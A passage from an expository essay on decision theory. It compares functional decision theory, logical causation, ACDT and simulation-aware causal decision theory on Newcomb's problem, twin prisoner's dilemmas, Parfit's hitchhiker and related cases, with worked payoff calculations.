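The screens remain correlated even for someone who knows the state of both machines. Once she learns the product, for instance from a pocket calculator, any remaining doubts about the two screens are independent of each other.

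Yudkowsky says that uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, because it obeys the same rules of dependence and screening off. He denies that drawing an arrow from O to a screen implies that numbers physically act on machines. Some commenters on Salamon's post wanted to do without the abstract object. One compared using it to explaining the similarity of two plants by a Platonic plant, and suggested directly relating the processes in two people's heads.

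Yudkowsky's other addition is to represent the agent's own decision as the output of a computation. He imagines Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy in an identical environment, and puts the million in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. Let L be the output of the computation that both of them run. With Andy's physical state at 7 a.m. held fixed, the graph is

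```
          L   output of Andy's computation
         / \
        v   v
  act  A     M   the copy's choice, hence the million
        \   /
         v v
          U   dollars
```

These are the arrows of the disposition graph, with L in place of N. The intervention do(L = l) deletes the factor P(L), just as do(N = n) deleted P(N), and leaves both arrows from L in place. Since a perfect copy always does what Andy does, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the values are $990,000 and $11,000.

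To argue for this graph, Yudkowsky considers Bob, a causal theorist who has watched a thousand games. Whenever Bob sees a player take one box, he correctly infers that it contains the million. When his own turn comes, he deletes the causes of his act, so he reasons with a different graph from the one that gave him correct answers a thousand times. He also has to imagine a world where he takes one box and a faithful copy of him takes two, so that a single computation has two different results. Yudkowsky thinks agents should never evaluate an option by imagining something they can see is inconsistent. He concedes that his own agent imagines impossible worlds too, since her computation has only one output, but she doesn't know which worlds are impossible until she has finished deciding.

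Even with these additions, some correlations remain irrelevant to her choice. In Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion, a gene makes people chew gum and makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, against which gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, abscesses kill 89% of those who chew gum and 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. In his graph, the gene affects which decision computation a person runs, but there is no arrow between the gene and the output of a computation. Intervening on L therefore changes whether the agent chews, but not how likely she is to have the gene. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of having it, her risk of death is 48.5% with gum and 55% without, so she chews.

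### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the logical node in FDT and named the relation its arrows represent *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. For example, two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 both subjunctively depend on the sum, even if humans built one and aliens the other.

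Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other subjunctively, because the scribe could have bought a green one without changing the colour of the one in Tokyo.

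FDT's formula is CDT's with L in place of A:

FDT: choose the output a with the highest E[U | do(L = a)]

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference between causal and functional agents using the philosophical distinction between a type and its tokens. A causal agent intervenes on one token, her own performance of the act. A functional agent intervenes on the type, and thereby on every instance of the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares take no view on what kind of thing a function is, and say they use the distinction only to make the theory easier to explain.

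### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In Yudkowsky and Soares's main example, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms and can't communicate, but each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. With the payoffs from Spohn's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

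The story doesn't explain why the twins reason alike. Suppose that they are two programs compiled from the same file of source code S. Each compiled program is a policy Π, which determines an act A:

```
                    S   shared source code
                   / \
                  v   v
   her program  Π₁     Π₂  her twin's program
                 |     |
                 v     v
       her act  A₁     A₂  her twin's act
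                  \   /
                   v v
                    U   her payoff
```

If the agent intervenes on A₁, her twin still cooperates with some fixed probability c. As in Spohn's game, defecting is then better by 1, so she defects.

Intervening on Π₁ deletes the factor P(Π₁ | S). The twin's program still depends on S, but the agent's program no longer does. The twin again cooperates with probability c, and the agent again defects.

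Intervening on S changes both programs. If S is code that cooperates, both players cooperate and she gets 2. If it is code that defects, she gets 1.

The logical graph omits S and the two programs and has arrows from L to A₁ and A₂. Intervening on L also gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

| Intervention on | Cooperate | Defect | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| her act A₁ | 2c | 1 + 2c | defect |
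| her compiled program Π₁ | 2c | 1 + 2c | defect |
| the shared source code S | 2 | 1 | cooperate |
| the logical node L | 2 | 1 | cooperate |

Every arrow out of S represents ordinary physical causation. So if the twins are copies of a single original, and the agent may treat that original as her decision node, she can cooperate without appealing to logical causation. The same reasoning applies to Barnett's machines that run the professor's whiteboard algorithm, and to a predictor who has read the agent's code or scanned her brain, as in most versions of Newcomb's problem.

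Logical causation makes a difference when the two players' code was not copied from a common original. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory. A member of one species defects if she intervenes on her own source code, because that doesn't affect the other player, but cooperates if she intervenes on the logical node L. The usual story of the twins doesn't specify how their code came to match, so a purely physical theory doesn't determine what the agent should do until someone fills in that history. Defenders of logical nodes can say that it shouldn't matter whether someone copied her twin's code or wrote it afresh. A causal theorist can reply that causal reasoning depends on this sort of fact.

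S and L also differ when the agent has read the source code. If she knows every line of the file, she is no longer uncertain about the physical common cause. But, as in the calculator case, she may not know what the program will do, and she still expects her twin to do the same as she does. To intervene on S, she has to suppose that the file contains something other than what she read, which is false but coherent, whereas to intervene on L she has to suppose that the same file produces a different output, which may be logically impossible.

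That seems to favour S, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar theory, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that the predictor has predicted the function she actually uses. To keep the prediction accurate, she must imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function treats it as if it behaved like the new one, which is just as impossible. This is a good objection when the other player's program has a separate origin, but it is much weaker when he runs or reads S, because the change then reaches him along the physical arrows.

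Few opponents are exact twins. Let s be the agent's credence that her opponent's act is an output of her own algorithm, and suppose that otherwise the opponent cooperates with probability c whatever she does:

E[U | do(L = cooperate)] = 2s + 2c × (1 − s)

E[U | do(L = defect)] = s + (1 + 2c) × (1 − s)

The difference is 2s − 1, so she should cooperate if s is above one half. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and defecting always brings an extra $1,000, so the threshold for s falls to 0.1%.

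*Operationalizing FDT* (2026), a post on how to make the theory precise, describes a case in which someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances and offers each copy a button. Every press costs the agent $1, but she gets $1,000 if at least two copies press. Intervening on L changes all three acts together, so pressing is worth $997 and not pressing is worth nothing. If she intervenes on a single act and expects the other copies not to press, her press costs $1 and achieves nothing.

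A reader replied that a causal agent can keep to the best policy if the copies can randomise. With these payoffs, each copy should press with a probability of about 0.9995. The chance that exactly one of the other two presses is then 0.001, so one more press is worth 0.001 × $1,000 = $1, which is what it costs. The agent is therefore indifferent and has no reason to deviate. But refusing is also stable when the other copies refuse, and it is more robust. The reply also doesn't help the deterministic agent the post describes.

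### CDT with two changes

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, another presentation of FDT, calls the theory structurally similar to CDT. FDT can usefully be read as CDT with logical causation in place of physical causation and a policy in place of an act. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which agents choose policies, although this matters only in certain multi-agent problems and in none of the problems in their paper.

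Each change solves a different problem. The agent needs logical arrows when her twin's code has a separate origin. In that case it doesn't matter whether she chooses an act or a policy, because she has observed nothing relevant. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, physical arrows are enough because the predictor has studied her, but she has to choose a policy and ignore what she sees.

| The agent chooses | Arrows | Twin with separately written code | Transparent boxes |
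|---|---|---|---|
| an act | physical | defect | two boxes |
| a policy, ignoring what she sees | physical | defect | one box |
| the output for her present situation | logical | cooperate | depends on how do() treats what she sees |
| a policy, ignoring what she sees | logical | cooperate | one box |

*Cheating Death in Damascus* supports the change to logical arrows by arguing that the agent controls her twin's algorithm as well as her own. She controls her own because she is free to cooperate or defect, and her twin's is the same algorithm. A causal theorist can accept that there is only one algorithm and still deny that she controls her twin's. He may say that she controls only how the algorithm runs in her room, just as someone who changes the ending of her own copy of a novel doesn't change the other copies.

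### Which logical arrows exist

Logic determines an algorithm's output on a given input. If it outputs "cooperate", it could no more have output "defect" than 6,288 + 1,048 could have been something other than 7,336. FDT therefore requires agents to reason about what would follow if something impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that a complete theory would have to explain when two algorithms are similar enough to count as one, and leaves both tasks to later work.

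Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also often notice when someone is predicting them and think about how their choices bear on the prediction. These examples show that such reasoning is possible in familiar cases, but they don't provide a rule for drawing the arrows when people disagree about where they go.

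Even the standard examples require some judgement. Yudkowsky defines a computation as an algorithm with its inputs fixed, so if Andy is in a green room and his copy is in a blue one, they aren't running the same computation. Yudkowsky still expects them to choose alike, because neither knows that the colour has any significance. That expectation is an empirical one about Andy's mind and doesn't follow from the definition.

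For a predictor who sometimes errs, Yudkowsky gives the prediction its own node and draws an arrow to it from Andy's computation. He reasons that changing Andy's computation would change the predictor's simulation, but changing the simulation would not change Andy. He admits that this is "somewhat ad-hoc" and that causal networks may be the wrong tool for uncertainty about mathematics. The change he describes would also change Andy's program, so his argument is good evidence for a physical arrow from the program to the prediction. It is less clear that the argument supports an arrow from the program's output.

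In a case from the comments on Salamon's post, the predictor, Omega, looks only at a coloured dot on each player's forehead and doesn't simulate anyone. People with a red dot have a mental disorder that makes them answer "one box" to every question. People with a blue dot have working brains, and all of them so far have taken both boxes. The commenter concludes that an agent with a blue dot should take both boxes, because Omega's guess depends on the dot and not on her algorithm.

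In reply, another comment considers how Omega chose its rule. If Omega watched earlier players who ran the same algorithm as the agent, their choices were also outputs of L, so the graph has an arrow from L to Omega's rule. In that case, if L had been "one box", Omega would have filled the box on seeing a blue dot. If Omega found its rule in some other way, the arrow may not exist. Omega's record of correct predictions could be the same in both cases, so the agent can't infer the arrow from that record.

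She also can't test for it by experiment. A council can ban ice-cream vans and see whether drownings fall, but nobody can change the product of 678 and 987 and see whether the screens change. Yudkowsky accepts that evidential, causal and timeless decision theory are all unfalsifiable for a related reason. They differ on what would have happened if an agent had decided otherwise, and what she observes after acting is consistent with all three. He imagines a causal theorist proposing a test in which an outside force, unknown to the predictor, presses the one-box button for him. The box would be empty, as CDT implies. But this tests do(A), and a timeless theorist doesn't deny that do(A) has that result.

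### Parfit's hitchhiker and two versions of do()

Suppose that everyone agreed about the arrows. They could still disagree about what it means to intervene on a logical node, as *Operationalizing FDT* shows with Parfit's case of the driver in the desert. The driver rescues the agent only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. Rescue is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1. L is the output of her algorithm, and R is whether the driver rescues her:

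```
            L   output: pay or refuse
           / \
          v   v
  payment A <- R   rescue
           \  /
            vv
            U
```

FDT is supposed to reason that if L is "pay", she is rescued and pays, for a total of 999, and if L is "refuse", she stays in the desert and gets 0. But when she has to choose, she is already in town and knows that the rescue took place. The post distinguishes two definitions of do() that handle this knowledge differently:

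- Cut the arrows into the node, then condition on the node's new value, keeping everything the agent has observed.
- Cut the arrows into the node, forget the observed values of everything downstream of it, then condition on its new value.

In a physical graph the definitions agree because an act's effects come after it, so the agent hasn't observed any of them when she chooses and has nothing to forget. In the logical graph, the rescue is downstream of L even though it is in her past.

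| | Pay | Refuse | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the observation of R | 999 | 1,000 | refuse |
| Forget the observation of R | 999 | 0 | pay |

The figures in the top row assume that the driver can make mistakes. If he never does, being rescued and then refusing has probability zero, so conditioning on it leaves the value of refusing undefined. With the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, if the agent forgets the rescue, paying is worth 0.99 × 999 = 989.01 and refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

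A separate choice is whether to cut the arrows into L at all. An agent who neither cuts nor forgets is following EDT and refuses to pay. If she forgets the rescue without cutting, she pays. The post leaves open whether cutting is better, but notes that the two forgetting rules give different results in a logical version of XOR Blackmail. In this version, the agent has found a proof that either she will die soon or she will burn $10, but not both. The agent who doesn't cut burns the money, even though this does nothing to prevent her death.

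Forgetting downstream observations is weaker than the updatelessness of the previous section. Suppose a fact of arithmetic replaces the coin toss in the case of the wealthy psychologist. That fact isn't downstream of L, so do(L) doesn't make the agent forget it, and she refuses to hand over the $5 unless she adopts a further rule. In the hitchhiker case, forgetting alone explains why the agent pays. She would also pay with a physical policy node if she ignored the rescue, as Barnett's treatment of the case showed, so her willingness to pay is no evidence for logical arrows.

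### Looking for logical arrows

*Operationalizing FDT* proposes to find the arrows through conditional independence. For example, ice-cream sales and drownings are correlated, but they are independent given the temperature. The agent guesses the graph by intuition and checks whether the independences it implies hold in her own probabilities for the logical facts. If they don't, she revises the graph.

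This works only while she doesn't know the product. Once she knows it is 669,186, she gives that fact a probability of 1, which makes it independent of everything else. Her probabilities then contain no correlation between the two screens, and so no evidence of an arrow. The post suggests ways around this. She could rewind her beliefs to a time before she knew the answer, or erase the arguments that led her to it. If she is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them step by step, she could use the probabilities from an earlier step.

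A different proposal doesn't require artificial ignorance. It starts from algorithmic mutual information:

I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

K(X) is the length of the shortest program that produces X, so I(X : Y) is the length saved by producing X and Y together. The post applies this idea to proofs. Two claims are dependent if the shortest proof of both is shorter than their shortest separate proofs combined. Suppose it takes 1,000 lines to work out what the twins' algorithm does, and 10 more lines to derive either twin's act. Two separate proofs take 2,020 lines in total and a joint proof takes 1,020, so the acts are dependent. People are often confident of a claim without a proof, so the post proposes extending the measure to heuristic arguments.

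One reader objected that this captures only positive dependence, though claims can also count against each other. The reply, in another comment, was that having a proof of one claim can never make it harder to prove a second. That explains why the measure is never negative, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because only true claims have proofs, at least in a consistent system. The agent also needs to know what would be true if her algorithm produced an output that it doesn't in fact produce.

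The measure is also symmetric, so she can't use it alone to work out which way an arrow points. Independence patterns among several variables sometimes reveal the direction, but different graphs may fit the same patterns and still disagree about the effects of interventions. The post acknowledges this and suggests that realistic graphs are rich enough for some further dependence to distinguish between them. Spohn's reduced graph of Newcomb's problem had only two variables, and the direction of one arrow determined whether to take one box or two.

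The post's version of FDT has another drawback, because a functional agent counts what all her copies do as an effect of her choice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes the agent once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Many philosophers think that when she wakes she should give tails a probability of 2/3. Suppose that at each waking she can bet $3 on tails to win $1. If she uses that probability and reasons that her choice settles the bet at both tails wakings, she values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = $0.33 and accepts. But over many tosses she loses an average of 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $2 = $0.50 per toss, because she has counted the second waking twice, once in her probability and once in her winnings.

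To prevent this, the post tells her never to update on observations, though she may still learn from her own reasoning. She may use the product of two numbers if she works it out in her head, but not if she reads it off a calculator, because that counts as an observation. The post calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly. A reader asked why giving up empirical updates should be unfortunate, since it removes the double counting.

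The post says that a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason, but it compares theories largely by whether their advice in particular cases seems right. Another reader thought the comparison should start with what it means for a decision to have good consequences, and whether that notion is causal or evidential. The objection also applies to the choice between the two versions of do(), since the post's reason for forgetting the rescue is that an agent who remembers it won't pay. If a version of do() is chosen because it makes her pay, it can't also explain why she should.

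## Leaving the decision in place: added arrows and simulated copies

A functional agent moves her decision up to a logical node and then has to find out where its arrows lead. A causal agent can leave her decision at the physical act and still take one box. She may learn from experience to draw an arrow from her act to the prediction, or she may suspect that she is a simulation run by the predictor. If she is, her act comes before the prediction and can cause it in the ordinary way.

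### Learning which arrows leave the act

The post *ACDT*, whose title stands for "(a)causal decision theory", describes an agent who starts as CDT does, by cutting the arrows into her act. She then considers adding an arrow from the act to each of the other nodes, works out which of the resulting graphs best fits her experience, and picks the act that does best under an intervention in that graph. In Newcomb's problem she compares two graphs:

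```
   WITHOUT THE ARROW             WITH THE ARROW

  act  A     M  million        act  A --> M  million
        \   /                        \   /
         v v                          v v
          U  dollars                   U  dollars
```

Suppose the box is full half the time whatever she does if there is no arrow, and the prediction matches her act 99% of the time if there is one. Each correct prediction multiplies the odds in favour of the arrow by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. One-boxing becomes better once her credence in the arrow passes 1/980, the same threshold as for Spohn's graph. Eleven correct predictions in a row are enough to raise a credence of one in a million above that threshold.

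But she has to try both acts. If she always takes both boxes and always finds the opaque one empty, she can explain this by supposing that the predictor never fills it. She can also learn from other players, but only after learning that their results are evidence about her own. Timeless and updateless theories assume from the start that similar agents in similar situations get similar results.

There are some arrows she can never test. For example, if the million goes to a distant charity and she never finds out whether it arrived, her experience can't favour either graph. *ACDT* suggests adjusting her prior instead, so that she gives the arrow a high probability whenever she sees the kind of evidence that would convince us a predictor was accurate.

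### What the data show about the smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent cuts the arrow from the lesion to smoking and considers adding arrows from smoking to the lesion and to cancer. If she could test herself for the lesion, she could smoke in some weeks and not in others, and would find that the test result never changed. She would then reject the arrow from smoking to the lesion and choose to smoke.

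Records of other people, however, support not smoking. If people smoke exactly when they have the lesion, 99% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get cancer. An agent who treats these people as similar to herself will add an arrow from smoking to cancer. Her figures then match EDT's, so she doesn't smoke.

A randomised trial would correct her. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) imagines one in which researchers randomly assign people to smoke or not and find the same cancer rate in both groups. But a similar trial would also remove the arrow in Newcomb's problem. If a coin toss after the prediction decides how many boxes each player takes, one-boxers and two-boxers will find the million equally often. So an agent who trusts only randomised trials smokes and takes two boxes, while an agent who trusts ordinary records doesn't smoke and takes one box.

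To smoke and take one box, she needs data about choices that she, or agents like her, make by their usual method, including when they try an act to see what happens. A lesion that makes people crave cigarettes has no influence on someone who smokes on alternate weeks as an experiment. A predictor who has read her source code can foresee her experiments too, so her choice of boxes still correlates with the million. This is probably the best case for ACDT, but it depends on how the lesion works. Neal also describes a lesion that affects which decision rule people use, in a world where everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. If that lesion also influenced her experiments, smoking would still correlate with the lesion, and she would learn the arrow and refrain. Neal thinks that people in this world should still smoke.

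Whether she finds an arrow also depends on whose records she pools. In another of Neal's cases, the predictor makes a single prediction for a whole town and fills everyone's opaque box if most of them would take only that box. The players know that 80% of them choose alike, but not which choice the majority makes. Within one town, one-boxers and two-boxers find the same thing in the opaque box, so she finds no arrow. If she combines the records of many towns, half of them with one-boxing majorities, the box is full for 80% of one-boxers and 20% of two-boxers, and the arrow appears. Neal recommends taking both boxes, since anyone who does leaves with $1,000 more than anyone in the same town who takes one.

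The nearest case in *ACDT* is the original version of XOR Blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. An evidential agent pays, because people who receive the letter and pay never have termites. According to the post, an agent who meets this problem often enough will learn that her act has an arrow to the letter but none to the termites, and will refuse to pay.

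That depends on her counting the rounds in which no letter came. If 10% of houses have termites, people who would pay receive the letter 90% of the time and people who would refuse receive it 10% of the time, but 10% of each group have termites. If she looks only at rounds with a letter, an arrow from paying to the termites fits the data perfectly. Even with the right graph, she must ignore the letter when she compares her options. Given the letter, do(pay) still implies that there are no termites, and do(refuse) implies that there are. She refuses only under the version of do() that discards observations downstream of her choice, the same version that made the hitchhiker pay.

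*ACDT* mentions a narrower rule, under which the agent may add an arrow only if it reverses one she has cut. This rules out an arrow to the termites, which aren't a parent of her act. It doesn't help with smoking. The lesion is a parent of the act, so the rule still allows an arrow from the act to the lesion, and that arrow would make her refrain.

### Whether a learned arrow is causal

A commenter on the post found it easier to believe in an acausal decision theory than in a causal structure this flexible. A reply described a world where, as in films, every minor skill a person picks up turns out to be vital later. People there would have a different idea of what causes what. The post similarly argues that we learned about causation from experience, and might have learned something else if Newcomb problems were common. It takes no position on whether the added arrow points back in time or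 stands for a more complicated structure.

In Pearl's graphs, however, an arrow from A to M implies that setting A from outside can change M, and the coin-toss trial shows that setting A doesn't change M. Spohn's arrow from act to prediction fails the same test, but he can explain it by a common cause, the agent's decision. A learned arrow comes with no explanation. It summarises what has followed each act in the records the agent chose to use, and do(A = a) in the learned graph gives the same figure as conditioning on A = a in those records. So in Newcomb's problem, ACDT uses a causal procedure but takes its numbers from the correlation that EDT uses.

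An added arrow can't fully replace a policy node either. In another version of the wealthy psychologist's coin toss, the agent has seen tails and must decide whether to hand over $100. Had the coin landed heads, she would never have made that decision, so the arrow has no act to start from, and she refuses. *ACDT* concludes that she would have to add arrows from her policy instead.

### An agent who may be a simulation

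A predictor might work by scanning the agent and running a copy of her in front of simulated boxes. If the copy takes one box, he puts the million in the real box. The copy and the agent have the same thoughts and see the same room, so neither can tell whether she is the agent or the copy. Scott Aaronson and Neal suggested in 2005 and 2006 that this uncertainty matters to a causal theorist, and a mathematics student arrived at the idea independently in *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*.

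An added variable W, with the values copy and real, represents whether the agent is the simulated copy or the real one. There are now two acts, and W determines which of them the agent is choosing.

```
  copy's act  A′         A   real agent's act
              |          |
              v          |
     million  M          |
               \        /
                v      v
                   U   dollars for the real agent
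```

Let σ be her credence that she is the copy, and suppose for now that the simulation is perfect and that she cares about the real agent's money either way. If she is the copy, taking one box puts the million in the real box, which is worth $1,000,000 whatever the real agent then does. If she is the real agent, the contents are fixed and taking one box costs her $1,000. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

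σ × $1,000,000 − (1 − σ) × $1,000

At σ = 1/2 this is $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. If she also thinks that her counterpart is as likely to take one box as two, one-boxing is worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750. The advice flips where the two terms are equal:

σ = 1,000/1,001,000 = 1/1,001, or about 0.1%

The copy acts first, then the predictor fills the box, and then the real agent acts, so no choice affects anything earlier. This answers some readers of the post, who objected that a theory in which a choice affects an earlier prediction isn't CDT. The agent just doesn't know whether she is the copy or the real agent. A commenter compared her to someone who knows she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. Her choice changes either the prediction or the real act, whereas a functional agent's choice changes both.

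The argument also covers transparent boxes, if the predictor simulates how she would respond to a full box. Suppose she sees the million and expects to take one box. Both she and her copy see a full box, so σ is 1/2 and the advantage is again $499,500. If she expects to take both boxes, the real box will be empty, so if she sees a full one she must be the copy. She then has even more reason to take only one box. Unlike an updateless agent, she never has to ignore what she sees.

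The possibility of being a simulated copy even gives a causal agent a reason to pay the psychologist the $5. Suppose the psychologist simulates the agent only when the coin lands heads, and shows the copy tails. An agent who sees tails is then as likely to be the copy as the real agent, so paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50, the same as before the toss.

### How likely she is to be the copy

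Whether the value matches the one before the toss depends on how she divides her credence. Suppose the predictor simulates her with probability k and otherwise fills the box at random, so his accuracy is (1 + k)/2. Before the game, a policy of one-boxing is worth k × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than a policy of two-boxing.

Philosophers disagree about σ here, as they do about the Sleeping Beauty problem. "Halfers" hold that finding herself in front of the boxes tells her nothing about whether the predictor ran a simulation. She gives that possibility credence k, splits it between the copy and the real agent, and gets σ = k/2. "Thirders" count the expected number of agents in each position. There are k copies and one real agent on average, so σ = k/(1 + k), and the causal advantage of one-boxing becomes

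(k × $1,000,000 − $1,000)/(1 + k)

The thirder's advantage from one-boxing always has the same sign as the advantage before the game, but the halfer's can have the opposite sign. For example, if the predictor is right 50.08% of the time, k is 0.0016, and one-boxing is better by $600 before the game and by about $599 for the thirder. The halfer finds it about $199 worse and takes both boxes.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how far the thirder's success extends. They start from Generalised Thirding (GT), a rule that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 1997. It gives an agent's credence that she is in situation s as

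P(s) = expected number of times s occurs / expected number of times any such situation occurs

Cooper and colleagues count a policy as acceptable to a causal agent if it is *ratifiable*, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it sees no act that would do better. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved that when all the dependence comes from exact copies, the policy with the highest expected utility in advance is ratifiable under GT. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors and twins who depend on the agent in other ways. They calculate a policy's expected utility in advance by conditioning on the policy, as an evidential theorist would.

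In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. A drug makes Theodora forget her first choice, so she chooses twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Three copies of Dorothea would produce exactly this curve if Theodora followed the majority of them with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if three copies of her were involved in each of Theodora's two choices. That makes six copies and one original, so her credence that she is a copy is 6/7.

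No finite number of copies can reproduce certain other curves, such as one that contains a square root. A local version of the rule only has to match the effects of small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow. Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT) does not use copies. It gives each predictor or twin a weight and specifies how the agent's act would change what that predictor or twin does if she were in its place.

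| Belief rule | What the agent counts | Condition on the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| GT | exact copies | exact copies account for all of it |
| GT with global simulations | a fixed number of imagined copies | a polynomial in the probabilities of her acts, with no negative coefficients |
| GT with local simulations | a number that may vary with her policy | differentiable |
| GGT | weighted predictors and twins | differentiable |

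Under all four rules, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise its expected utility in advance. The best policy is always ratifiable, but others may be too. Suppose the payoffs are 3 each for joint cooperation, 2 each for joint defection, and, when only one twin defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. Dorothea's best policy is then to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. Never cooperating is also ratifiable and is worth about 2.08. So is cooperating with probability 0.36, although this is her worst policy, worth about 1.68. These results show that a causal agent can keep to the best policy, but they don't show that causal reasoning will lead her to it.

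If the dependence is continuous but not differentiable, the agent can use closer and closer approximations, and some sequence of ratifiable policies for those approximations converges to the best policies for the original problem. If the dependence is discontinuous, the method can fail entirely. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, the best policy isn't ratifiable under any reasonable belief rule. A reasonable rule here gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, gives none to situations that can't arise, and treats the agent's act as making the copy's matching act more likely.

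The agent and her copies must also be able to randomise independently. Suppose she can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in whichever box her copy didn't take. If she and her copy choose at random and independently, she finds the $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average. If the copy's random choices always match hers, she never finds the $3 and does best to buy neither box. But a causal agent who gives any credence to being the real one would rather pay for the box that her copy is less likely to take, so buying neither isn't ratifiable.

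### A predictor who simulates no one

If the predictor reads a gene instead of simulating the agent, the agent can't be a simulated copy. The student in *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* replies that a reliable predictor must be a reliable simulator, because if the predictor couldn't model some part of the agent's thinking, she could base her choice on that part and make his prediction fail. Neal agrees that near-perfect prediction requires simulation. But Newcomb's problem needs an accuracy of only a little over 50%, and Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians where a predictor might reach 80% using church membership, library loans or bowling scores. Neal recommends taking two boxes in that case and one box when the predictor simulates thoughts, and thinks both recommendations follow from CDT.

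An agent who is unsure how the predictor works will usually still take one box. If she is 99% sure that it reads a gene and gives a 1% chance that it runs a perfect simulation of her, then k is 0.01 and taking one box is better by $9,000/1.01, or about $8,900. She takes both boxes only if she is almost certain that no one is simulating her.

Cooper and colleagues suggest a bolder reply, that she should identify with the prediction even if no simulation takes place. Perhaps whether she can identify with something depends only on how it behaves, and a prediction that will match her act behaves as she does. GGT makes this precise. For a predictor with 99% accuracy, it allows her to give herself and the prediction equal weight, which makes one-boxing better by 0.5 × $980,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $489,500. It also allows her to give the prediction twice the weight and her act half as much influence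 over it. Her credence that she is the prediction is then 2/3, and one-boxing is better by about $326,000. Infinitely many weights are valid and all favor one-boxing, so it is hard to see the credence as an ordinary belief about where she is.

The definition also applies to the smoking lesion. If the agent's policy is evidence about whether she has the lesion, and the dependence is smooth, GGT lets her give some credence to being the lesion, and she refrains from smoking. A defender could restrict identification to things that reason as the agent does, but that would exclude the gene test as well as the lesion.

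### What the copy wants and what she knows

The $499,500 figure also depends on the copy caring about the real agent's money. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail here. The copy will never spend the million, and she may cease to exist as soon as she has chosen. If she doesn't care about the real agent, one-boxing gains her nothing if she is the copy and costs her $1,000 if she is real, so she takes both boxes. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and the real agent, who reasons in the same way, gets $1,000.

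However, the copy doesn't have to care much about the real agent. If she has nothing to gain for herself and values each of the real agent's dollars at a fraction v of one of her own, then at σ = 1/2 one-boxing is better whenever v is above 0.1%. An agent who wants the money for a hospital has the same aim whether she is the real agent or the copy. The student adds that anyone designing a utility-maximising agent would want its simulations to act for the real one. That is a good reason to build an agent that way, but it doesn't give a selfish copy a reason to take one box.

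Finally, the agent may know that she is real. If someone she trusts completely tells her so, σ is zero and she takes both boxes. A faithful simulation would include the same assurance, so hearing it proves she is real only if the speaker never lies, even to copies. In that case no copy hears it, and the predictor must have simulated her in a slightly different situation. He may still predict her choice correctly, because most people would choose the same way with or without the assurance.

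Cooper and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with twins who wear differently coloured shoes. If each twin looks at her feet, she knows which one she is, and the causal argument for cooperating disappears even though the two still choose alike. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to give credence to situations in which she would see something different from what she actually sees. A twin in red shoes can then treat it as possible that she is the twin in blue shoes. This restores the agreement with the best policy, but it requires her to disregard evidence she can plainly see, as the updateless agent did in front of the transparent boxes.

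## When moving the decision reproduces the rival theory, and when it does not

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, intervening on the disposition, on Spohn's decision, on the policy or on the logical node gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same figures as EDT. This agreement follows from a short argument that covers every problem with the same structure. The agreement can fail when one of the argument's assumptions does not hold.

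### Why the figures match

Let N be the upstream node, A the act, and Y all the other variables that bear on the payoff U. Assume that:

- N has no parents.
- A is a one-to-one function f of N, so that each value of N leads to an act of its own.
- The agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses.

If she also gives every value of N some positive probability, then for each value n

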